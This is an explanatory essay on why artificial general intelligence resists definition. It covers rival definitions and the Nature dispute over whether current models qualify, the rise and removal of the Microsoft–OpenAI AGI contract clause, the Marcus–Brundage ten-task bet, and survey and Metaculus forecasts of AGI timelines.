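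The AGI Society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. The proof may be evidence of what OpenAI can build, but Astra should not be credited with the discovery. Most definitions of AGI require one machine to have all the abilities they list, so a company can't meet them by using a different model for each ability.

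Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed one of the more usable tests on the list. It has ten very different tasks, and they said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. This rule sets a threshold but allows for some unevenness in ability, since a machine could fail two tasks and still pass. But another researcher could choose ten other tasks, and nothing in the AGI Society's comparison shows which set is right.

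### One claim under six families of definition

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a June 2026 preprint by the management researcher J. E. Aguilera Briones, tests one claim against different definitions of AGI. The claim is that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones grouped published definitions by what they count as an achievement, then checked whether the claim holds under each group.

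| Family | What it counts | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Success at tasks | Yes |
| Capability levels | Position on a scale of ability and breadth | No |
| Psychometric | A profile of mental abilities | No |
| Skill acquisition | Efficiency at learning new tasks | No |
| Economic | Replacement of human work | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Deflationary | Nothing, since it rejects the question | Refuses to answer yes or no |

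So the claim succeeds under only one family, in large part because of its wording. Hendrycks and colleagues also use the standard of a "well-educated adult", but they require the adult's full range of abilities, while the claim covers only "many" tasks. A speaker can therefore gain the credibility of a demanding definition while meeting an easy one.

The exercise is more an illustration than a measurement. Aguilera Briones chose, grouped and scored the definitions alone, and accepts that others need to repeat the work before anyone can call the method valid. Someone who grouped the definitions differently might get two families with a positive result, or none.

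The evidence is also old, dating from 2024 and 2025. In 2025 the best competition entry on Chollet's puzzles solved only 24% of a private set, so "no" was an easy verdict under skill acquisition. Astra now scores near the maximum on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness, so that verdict would now need some argument. The psychometric verdict is similarly dated because it is based on GPT-5.

Aguilera Briones says that three leading definitions describe three separate quantities rather than giving three estimates of one. This is consistent with a strong general factor, because separate quantities can be correlated. Height and weight are correlated, for example, but we can't find out whether "big" means tall or heavy by taking more measurements.

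### The dispute in Nature

Early in 2026, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in Nature that AI already has human-level intelligence. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, quotes their definition of general intelligence, which requires "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities". Breadth means ability in many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance within them. Clear cases of general intelligence set the standard for what is sufficient. The clearest cases are people, who make mistakes and have gaps in their knowledge, so Chen and colleagues think it is unfair to demand perfection from a machine.

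In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of a reply they also published in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say developers increasingly train models on benchmarks or very similar material, so the scores overstate how well the models cope with anything new. They cite medical research in which models kept giving correct answers after researchers removed key information, which suggests that the models were relying on shortcuts. The models also became unstable when the conditions changed slightly.

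In another study, people and language models rated how reliable news sources were. Their ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident answers. This is some of the best evidence in the reply because it shows a difference in behaviour that the matching ratings did not reveal.

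The economic evidence is weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. But this is a forecast, and productivity depends on how fast companies change as well as on what machines can do. Factories took decades to reorganise around the electric motor, even though it worked well from early on.

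Researchers could settle most of these points by giving models new, secret tasks, changing small details, and seeing whether their performance falls more than people's does. If it fell no more than people's, Quattrociocchi and colleagues would have to give up a large part of their case. If it collapsed, Chen and colleagues would have trouble defending "depth".

The rest of the dispute is about how to use the term "AGI". Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, and could do it with photographs they had never seen. Few would conclude that the pigeons reasoned about people as we do. But suppose a machine matched people at every task, including new and altered ones, by a process very different from ours. Whether to call it AGI would be a decision about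 the term, and no further test of its behaviour would settle it.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in a wide range of environments, and cite Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition. That definition does emphasise breadth, but it only weakly supports their argument. It scores an agent only by the rewards it earns, whatever its internal process, and it sets no threshold, so it can't be used to show that today's models fall short of an original standard. The history of the term supports them better, since the people who popularised it wanted machines that could adapt to unfamiliar problems.

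Salvaggio also objects that it is circular to treat thoughtful-looking text as evidence of thought, because engineers design language models to produce such text. This is a good reason to discount a pleasant conversation. The objection is weaker for code, which either runs or doesn't, and Salvaggio accepts that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. He suspects that calling the models AGI is "a category choice", and the untestable part of the dispute does look like one.

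### Whether the disagreement is about values

The tests may disagree because people who define AGI want different things. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning that the word both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. When we call someone intelligent, we describe what they can do and also express approval of it. So even a technically worded definition of AGI includes a judgement about which abilities are worth having or building.

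Tests and definitions of AGI depend on specific judgements about what should count. OpenAI's charter counts economically valuable work, which excludes work that nobody pays for. Google DeepMind's levels leave out physical tasks, with no reason given, while the coffee test requires a body. Some definitions require human-like processes, and others are based only on results. Each choice could also affect what people build, since a laboratory that aims at office work has little reason to develop a robot hand.

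Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, including Salvaggio, argue in a later paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), that the vagueness damages research. Using the same word makes people seem to share a goal when they don't. The vagueness also makes claims hard to refute, because a researcher who never said what a claim about AGI predicts can interpret almost any result as progress towards AGI. They recommend that researchers pursue several specific goals instead.

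The mechanism is believable, but the paper supports it only with arguments and examples. It doesn't compare research done in the name of AGI with similar research that avoids the term, so it can't show how much of the bad science would disappear if researchers stopped using the term. Weak experiments are also common in fields that have nothing to do with AGI. The pursuit of AGI has produced some precise tests, including ARC-AGI. The paper acknowledges that ARC-AGI tries to encourage a wider range of approaches, but doubts that this outweighs the harm of another contest for high scores.

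People can measure something whose definition includes a value judgement once they agree on that judgement, as with the list of work that OpenAI's charter would need. But they may never agree about AGI if it is what the philosopher W. B. Gallie, in the 1950s, called an essentially contested concept, one whose proper use people permanently dispute because it carries a value judgement. His examples included art and democracy. Two people can have the same facts about a country's elections and courts and still disagree about whether it is democratic, because one cares most about majority rule and the other about protecting minorities.

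Aguilera Briones finds that AGI has several features Gallie listed. It implies approval, it has many parts, people revise its meaning as new cases appear, and rival parties know that others use it differently. Gallie also required the rivals to recognise a common exemplar, an original case from which they all take the concept. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI has one.

The human mind is the obvious candidate for the shared example in Gallie's account. Chen and colleagues, Hendrycks and colleagues, and Chollet all start from it but disagree about what makes it impressive. Chen and colleagues emphasize its breadth, Hendrycks and colleagues its full set of abilities, and Chollet its speed at learning. This is very close to the pattern Gallie described. Legg and Hutter's definition fits less well because it is meant to apply to any agent, so Gallie's account explains much of the argument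 about AGI but not every definition in it.

### A vague destination

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, accepts that AGI is vague but argues that a place with vague boundaries can still be a definite destination from far away. Nobody can say exactly where the Alps begin, but a driver leaving Amsterdam for the Alps knows roughly which way to go, and when passing through Belgium knows they haven't arrived yet.

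This seems right about the past. Deep Blue would have failed every definition of AGI that has a threshold, so researchers could work toward more general machines without agreeing on a threshold. The reply also counters the objection that a goal without a sharp boundary is meaningless, since most large goals, such as ending poverty or making a city safe, lack one too.

But the reply works only if progress towards one definition also brings the others closer, which depends on what the general factor reflects. If Epoch AI's "deep" world is the real one, it does, and the choice between definitions can wait. In the "contingent" world, the choice has to be made early, because a developer could meet OpenAI's economic definition for office work and be little closer to a robot that makes coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

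Irving's reply also becomes less helpful as models get closer to AGI. By late 2026, the best models arguably met some definitions but not others, so "roughly that way" no longer answered the question people were asking. Anyone who has to act when AGI arrives needs a boundary, even an arbitrary one.

The two readings make different predictions as systems improve. If AGI is merely vague, disagreement should be greatest while machines are borderline cases and fade once they are clearly past the border, as the argument over whether a computer could beat the best human chess players did. If AGI is essentially contested, the argument should continue even after machines have passed all of today's tests, because people with different values will keep finding reasons to apply or withhold the term. Both readings predict disputes like those of 2026 when machines are near the border, so these disputes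 don't favour either.

Researchers could help tell the readings apart by making a fixed list of today's main definitions, with their thresholds, and checking each new model against all of them. If a machine eventually met every definition and almost everyone called it AGI, that would support Irving. If it met them all and informed people were still as divided as before, that would support Gallie.

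People sometimes add a requirement for a good reason, as many did when keyword programs fooled judges in the Turing test, so a new requirement is not always a sign that their values motivated it. Participants would therefore have to state in advance which results they would accept as sufficient. That may be hard, since Quattrociocchi and colleagues already hold that success on benchmarks isn't enough, however many tasks the benchmarks cover.

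## Contracts and wagers that had to say what counts as AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI had to agree in advance how to decide whether AGI existed, because billions of dollars depended on the answer. Gary Marcus and a former OpenAI employee did the same for a much smaller sum. These are only a few cases, but they show how people define AGI when someone could lose money over the answer.

### The clause from 2019 to 2025

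Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI needed money for computing and planned to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" in return. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause from that phrase onwards.

According to Huxiu, Microsoft eventually committed $13 billion, received an exclusive commercial licence to OpenAI's models and became its only cloud provider. OpenAI insisted that Microsoft would lose its rights to any later technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had reached AGI. Huxiu explains this condition as a safeguard for OpenAI's promise that AGI would benefit all of humanity. Microsoft could earn as much as it liked from earlier systems, but AGI would be too important for one company to own.

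The clause let OpenAI decide whether AGI had been achieved, even though OpenAI stood to gain from declaring that it had. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* confirms that the power to declare AGI had rested solely with OpenAI's board, and Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. OpenAI could benefit without declaring AGI, because it could use the threat of a declaration in negotiations.

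In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, described documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to the passage Willison quotes, under an undisclosed 2023 agreement OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Huxiu describes this figure as a second trigger alongside the board's declaration, so the accounts differ on whether it was a definition of AGI or an extra condition.

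The $100 billion figure is a poor test of general intelligence. A company could earn that much from a program that only places advertisements, and a machine with every human ability would earn nothing if its owners gave it away. The figure makes more sense as protection for investors, since Microsoft wouldn't lose its rights until OpenAI had systems that could earn enough to pay them all in full. The two companies could still have disagreed about whether OpenAI had reached it, because accountants can only estimate the profits a system is able to make, rather than audit them as they would past profits.

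### From an expert panel to fixed dates

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) each published a summary of their new agreement. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI's business, worth roughly $135 billion. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration.

The companies didn't announce who would sit on the panel or what test it would use. The panel could block a premature declaration, but in the published terms it had no role until OpenAI made one. The agreement also limited how much computing power Microsoft could use if it built AGI with OpenAI's technology before anyone had declared it. This limit needed no panel because engineers can measure computing power.

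In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for recognising it remained the same. They changed the agreement again on 27 April.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until 2032, including models made after AGI | Until 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until AGI | Ended, though products still go to its cloud first in most cases |
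| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Until 2030, up to a total cap |

The word "AGI" doesn't appear in Microsoft's announcement of the April terms. The payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both concluded from this phrase that the AGI clause was gone.

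*OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the payments at 20% of revenue. If OpenAI's revenue were $50 billion a year, Microsoft would receive $10 billion. Under the October terms, a panel of experts could have ended the payments by deciding that a machine was generally intelligent.

### Brockman's "spiritual concept"

At the Astra briefing in September 2026, a reporter asked Greg Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. In The New Stack's account, which Siegler quotes, Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Tech Trenches quotes him as saying that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore".

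He spoke 129 days after the April amendment. Under the October terms, the panel would have had to review a formal declaration of AGI, and its confirmation would have ended OpenAI's payments and Microsoft's exclusive rights. By September, he could welcome reporters to "the AGI era" without triggering any of this.

Huxiu does not infer a motive from this order of events, because companies drop clauses for many commercial reasons and Brockman may well believe what he said. That caution is reasonable, but the change makes his remark weaker evidence. A declaration that had to convince a sceptical panel would be more informative than one that had no consequences for the speaker.

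OpenAI's leaders also disagreed among themselves. Huxiu reports that about a week earlier the chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Time that the company was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he was willing to call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said around the same time that OpenAI was 80% of the way there. Days before OpenAI launched Astra, Altman reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term". Under the old clause, the board would have had to choose between these views before declaring whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

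### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years. That December he made a bet with Marcus, who doubts that today's methods will lead to AGI. They listed ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, and Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and summarise it without spoilers or inventions; answer questions about a new novel, including what it only implies; write obituaries of New York Times quality with no made-up facts; learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it |
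| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs that cite no imaginary cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most able people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that software can check |

Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if Brundage wins, and Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if he loses. In an ordinary bet at those odds, Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even. But both men promised to donate their own sums whatever happened, so the result only decides who picks the charities for the whole $22,000. On the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters together gave Brundage a 17% chance.

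Marcus and Brundage will agree on a panel of judges, who may consult anyone and take months to decide. A task counts if AI could do it at a modest cost, for example a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried. The AI can be tailored somewhat to each task, as long as it isn't ten completely separate systems. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

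Even if a machine did all six tasks in the first two rows, Brundage would need two more from the last row to win, and almost no individual person could do two of those. Marcus and Brundage describe eight successes as strong evidence of generality, which is reasonable, but a lower score would be only weak evidence against generality. A machine with the full abilities of a well-educated adult, the standard that Hendrycks and colleagues use, could easily fail this test.

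### How many tasks AI can do now

The judges haven't ruled yet, so no task officially counts as done. But the AGI Society notes that Marcus already cited the list in his reply to Jensen Huang's claim that AGI had arrived. He had published the criteria almost two years earlier, so nobody could accuse him of inventing them to exclude Astra.

The video-game task looks closest to being met. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports that the model can finish the puzzle game Portal in a few hours. Portal isn't new to a model trained on internet text, because it came out in 2007 and many guides to it are online. Astra's results on the private games of ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence, but those games are small and simple, and the bet covers "almost any new video game".

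The evidence on mathematical proofs is strong but indirect. Huxiu reports that in August 2026 OpenAI published computer-checkable proofs of ten previously open problems, and Astra later helped to formalise the company's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI's own models had produced these proofs, whereas the bet requires systems to formalise other people's. A clarification suggests testing a system on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and requiring success on all 20.

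If independent checkers confirm the Navier–Stokes proof, Brundage could also claim the scientific discovery task. The judges would then have to decide whether a mathematical proof counts as a scientific discovery, and how much people helped. An unreleased model produced the proof, but that matters little here because the bet allows more than one system.

Several of the other tasks require reliability. A model that writes nine good legal briefs and invents a case in the tenth hasn't met the standard. Huxiu cites a measurement in which the length of task a model could complete alone fell from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rose from 50% to 80%. Assessing the books and screenplays requires taste, since judges would have to decide whether a book that had won nothing deserved a Pulitzer.

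On this evidence, AI has probably come close to doing two or three of the ten tasks. It may be able to do more of them, but demonstrations of similar work don't establish whether it meets the bet's terms.

### The offers to Elon Musk

Marcus has also tried to bet against Elon Musk. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk in June of that year over his optimism about AGI, in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. In 2024 Musk predicted that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Marcus disputed this in an open letter in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, and the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stake to $10 million.

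The letter gave a sum and a deadline, the end of 2025, but no test or judge. "Smarter than any one human" could mean better than each person overall or better than the best person at every task, which is far harder. Marcus later published lists of things AI would have to do, conceded that it might manage some of them in time, and noted that Musk hadn't taken the bet. The refusal is weak evidence of what Musk believed. He may have had doubts, but he may also have disliked the terms, and $10 million is trivial to him.

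### Who judges, who gains and what counts as "no"

| Case | Judge | Who gains from a "yes" | What produces a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI clause before October 2025 | OpenAI's board | OpenAI | Nothing in the reported terms; the board could only wait |
| AGI clause from October 2025 | OpenAI, then an expert panel | OpenAI | The panel rejects a declaration |
| Marcus–Brundage bet | A panel both men accept | Brundage, in reputation and choice of charity | Fewer than eight tasks by the end of 2027 |
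| 2024 offer to Musk | None named | Musk | The deadline passes, if both sides agree on a test |

The clause had no deadline of its own, so as long as OpenAI stayed silent, the answer was "not yet". The bet has a fixed date on which "not yet" becomes "no". The deadline makes the bet much easier to decide but narrows the question, since Brundage would still lose if a machine first did all ten tasks in January 2028.

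*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that a criterion is less suitable as a public standard when its author profits from the verdict, though that alone doesn't make it false. The original clause is a clear example. The paper also holds that nobody can adjudicate a contractual right that depends on AGI until someone has defined the term. This seems right, but the parties need to define it only for their own purposes. Marcus and Brundage could bet without settling what AGI means for everyone else because they agreed on ten tasks and a way to choose judges.

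### Why the clause disappeared

Microsoft and OpenAI may have given up on the clause because nobody could say when AGI had arrived. That fits fairly well with Microsoft's statement that the April agreement offered simplicity, certainty and greater predictability, since fixed dates are more predictable than a panel's opinion about intelligence. It also fits Altman's view that the term is poorly defined.

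But predictability is a weaker reason than it seems, because a payment that stopped when a volcano erupted would also be hard to plan for, even though everyone would recognize an eruption. The companies had set up the panel procedure only six months earlier and reaffirmed it in February, and there is no public sign that a panel ever tried and failed to reach a verdict. Contracts often include vague terms, such as "reasonable efforts", and courts still apply them.

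There is better evidence that the companies' interests had changed. Directions on Microsoft reports that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, that OpenAI planned to use many of Amazon's chips, and that Microsoft hinted at a dispute but took no legal action. OpenAI now had a strong reason to sell through other clouds, but Microsoft's exclusive rights stood in the way. In April OpenAI got the right to do so, along with a cap on its payments to Microsoft. In return, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue, and no declaration of AGI could end OpenAI's payments to Microsoft.

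The clause had also lost much of its original purpose by then. It was meant to keep AGI from coming under one company's control, but since October 2025 Microsoft's licence had included models made after AGI was reached. The clause still mattered mostly for deciding when certain payments and exclusive rights would end, and a contract can set fixed dates for that.

Changed interests therefore explain the timing better. They don't fully explain why the companies chose dates over a clearer trigger, such as a score on an agreed test, and the vagueness of AGI may have influenced that choice. Evidence that the companies tried to appoint the panel but couldn't agree on its members or its test would greatly strengthen the case that AGI was impossible to adjudicate.

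## Surveys and forecasting questions about when AGI will arrive

Microsoft and OpenAI could replace AGI with fixed dates, but forecasters have to estimate when AGI itself will arrive. Their answers are a useful check on their definition, because if a concept is clear, two wordings that mean the same thing should produce about the same forecast. Someone who expects London to have ten million residents by 2035 shouldn't change the year because the question says "a population of 10,000,000".

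### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group, has come close to running this check on AGI. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes two questions about when machines will outperform people at everything. AI Impacts gave each question to a different random subset of the sample, so the two groups of respondents shouldn't have differed much.

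The tasks question, with 1,714 respondents, was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The occupations question, with 774, was about "full automation of labor", the point at which "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that machines could do each one better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Both also include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

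The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but it didn't reach 50% for every occupation until 2116.

An occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks, including the task of coordinating the others. If machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation, so for any year $t$

$$P(\text{all occupations by } t) \ge P(\text{all tasks by } t)$$

The date for occupations should therefore be the same or earlier, but it was 69 years later, and every round of the survey has produced a similar gap.

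| Answers collected | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

AI Impacts published the last of these rounds only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, about 10% replied, and 1,580 remained in the analysis. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts drew its sample. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, so the 2042 estimate is weak evidence of what researchers thought after the models of 2025 and 2026 came out.

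### Possible reasons for the gap

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, though in the preprint of the same paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) they suggest that respondents may have pictured physical work when thinking about occupations but not tasks. The survey offers little support for this. Before the occupations question, AI Impacts asked people to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, followed by science, so many AI researchers apparently expected jobs like their own to be among the last automated.

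Some respondents may have ignored the instruction about feasibility and predicted when employers would replace people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, makes the same mistake when it states that full automation of labor "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", which contradicts the survey's wording. But this mistake could explain the whole gap only if respondents expected adoption to be very slow. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether they really expected people to build machines that were better at everything and then "sit on that for several generations". 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that respondents may have imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as priest, or may not have thought carefully about the questions.

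Only the tasks question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. This difference probably explains little of the gap. The tasks group gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047, so its figure for 2037 might have been about 30%, while the occupations group gave 10%. For the assumption alone to account for the drop from 30% to 10%, respondents would have had to expect a two-in-three chance that a major disruption would derail AI research within 14 years.

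The order of the questions is a more plausible cause of the gap. People who had just thought about surgeons, truck drivers and the last job to disappear were likely to take "all occupations" literally. People who read "every task" without examples may have pictured typical tasks. They may also have pictured short, separate assignments, whereas a job involves months of responsibility. In that case the gap reflects an ambiguity in the term AGI, which could mean a machine that can do any single piece of work or one that can do a whole job over time. AI Impacts could test these explanations by giving both questions the same introduction and examples.

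Part of the instability comes from the format of the question rather than from unclear definitions. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened. It asked the others for the chance that the milestone would happen within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. Both groups were given the same definition of high-level machine intelligence, but the 50% point was 17 years away in one format and 34 in the other.

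The exact dates also depend on how they were calculated. For each respondent, AI Impacts fitted a curve through three points, then averaged the curves and read off the year in which the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. The year 2116 is especially uncertain because it was 93 years away, far beyond the 50 years that AI Impacts usually asked about in the fixed-years format. It is more certain that the forecast for occupations is later than the one for tasks, since the 10% dates differ in the same direction (2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations).

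### The four requirements for "weakly general AI"

A forecasting website can reduce this ambiguity by listing exactly what a machine must do. Metaculus, where users predict events and revise their predictions, has done so for two questions about AGI. The less demanding question is when someone will announce the first "weakly general AI". *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarises its four requirements, all of which a typical college-educated person is supposed to find easy.

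In February 2026 Ethan Mollick counted three of them as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026).

| Requirement | Model that met it, by Mollick's count | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | GPT-4.5 | The contest no longer takes place |
| Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | GPT-3 | A high score on the original version may not count |
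| Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages | GPT-4 | The model must have trained on fewer than ten SAT papers |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | None | The game requires well-timed jumps |

The Loebner Prize was an annual contest in which judges chatted with programs and people. It last ran in 2019, so somebody would have to stage an equivalent. GPT-4.5's success in five-minute chats with ordinary participants may not be similar enough to count. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls the Loebner requirement the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which judges try to expose the machine. Metaculus's administrators have noted that Loebner judges used to ask Winograd questions, which test whether a reader can tell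 what a pronoun refers to, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big".

The SAT requirement specifies papers from about 2015 to 2020. The exam has since moved to a digital format, but old papers are easy to find, so a company that trains a model on much of the internet would have trouble showing that the data included fewer than ten of them. A model could be excellent at school mathematics and still fail this requirement because of its training data.

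GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 make success at the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* plausible, but the ARC-AGI-3 games are turn-based, while *Montezuma's Revenge* requires jumps timed to within half a second.

Metaculus also requires a single system to do all the tasks. According to the wording Matuschak quotes in his notes, the system must not be "cobbled together" from parts that each specialise in one task. Mollick's three successes came from three different models. A newer model could probably repeat all three, but someone would have to run the tests and publish the results.

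The harder question, about the first "general AI system", also has four requirements. The machine must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes images and audio, assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, average 90% on a broad set of exam questions with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. Today's language models are already good at exam questions and short programs, but assembling the model car requires a robot.

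A system could meet either list without being generally intelligent. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a play-money market, gave a 76% chance that its creator would not feel comfortable using the term AGI for the system that meets the harder list. So few people traded in it that the figure means little, but the market is an unusual attempt to bet on construct validity, or whether the criteria measure what they are meant to measure.

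### A date that moved away

In August 2025 the median forecast on Metaculus for weakly general AI was April 2027. By July 2026 it was August 2028. In those 11 months the expected date moved 16 months later, although AI improved a great deal. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* recorded an earlier median of October 2025.

Some of the delay may reflect a general change of mood among forecasters. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, which tracks individual forecasters' published views, reports that nearly all of those who changed their dates in 2025 moved them later. But everyone in its data who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. If the Metaculus median measured only expectations about AI, it should also have moved earlier during those months.

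The requirements could also explain the delay. Forecasters have to predict whether anyone will organise a Loebner-style contest, connect a general model to an Atari game from 1984, and satisfy the administrators about its training data. Laboratories have little commercial reason to do any of this. The median could therefore move later even as machines get closer to having the abilities that the requirements were meant to represent. With only two readings from this period, nobody can tell how much of the delay comes from the requirements and how much from doubts about AI.

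### Asking when experts will agree

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, uses a panel to judge whether AGI exists instead of a list of old contests and exams. In April and May 2026, it asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predictions) how likely it was that more than half of its panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It also asked when this would happen if it did.

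The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI for its panelists as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote instead defines AGI as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks. A system that outperformed 90% of professionals in each occupation, but never the best of them, could therefore meet the main definition but not the footnote's.

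The median expert gave an 80% chance of majority agreement before 2100, with 2050 as the median year if it happens. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with 2047. The institute's heading says that experts expect AGI "by 2050", but an 80% chance that it happens at all, times a 50% chance that it happens by 2050, is only 40%. On the experts' figures, the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. (This is a rough calculation, since it combines medians from different answers.)

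These dates are later than the 2042 date from AI Impacts' tasks question, even though the institute's definition leaves out physical work and allows a machine to cost more than a person. The two groups of experts differ, and the wait for agreement may add some years. Still, it is odd that a definition easier in several ways got a later date from people who answered more recently.

The institute had earlier asked panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most resembled a "rapid" progress scenario, and it reported the average answer, 23%, as the chance of that scenario. These are different claims, because an expert who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose the scenario thinks there is almost no chance of a majority choosing it. The institute corrected the wording after critics objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. Forecasters answering the 2026 question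 do give a probability, but it is the probability that a panel will agree.

Agreement among panelists can be a criterion of AGI if they are deciding what the term means, but it is only evidence if they are deciding whether a system meets an existing definition. The International Astronomical Union made the first kind of decision in 2006, when it voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. The vote changed how astronomers use the word but nothing about Pluto. Jurors in a theft trial make the second kind, because the law already defines theft and they must decide whether the defendant committed it. Their verdict is evidence of guilt, but they can convict an innocent person.

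The institute's panel is meant to work like a jury, applying a definition it has been given. A majority vote would be evidence that AGI exists, though the majority could be wrong. But no panelist will test a machine in every office occupation. Many would probably rely on general impressions, news reports and what their colleagues think, and they might use their own idea of AGI instead of the official one. The panel would then be more like the astronomers, and a majority would show mainly that experts had started calling machines AGI. The institute could reduce this risk by asking panelists about each part of the definition separately.

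### What the answers reveal about the concept

Surveys can show whether people who share a definition apply it in the same way. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% (23 researchers) said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. The sample is small, but most of the others said that AGI doesn't exist yet, although they had the same definition and access to much the same models as those 23.

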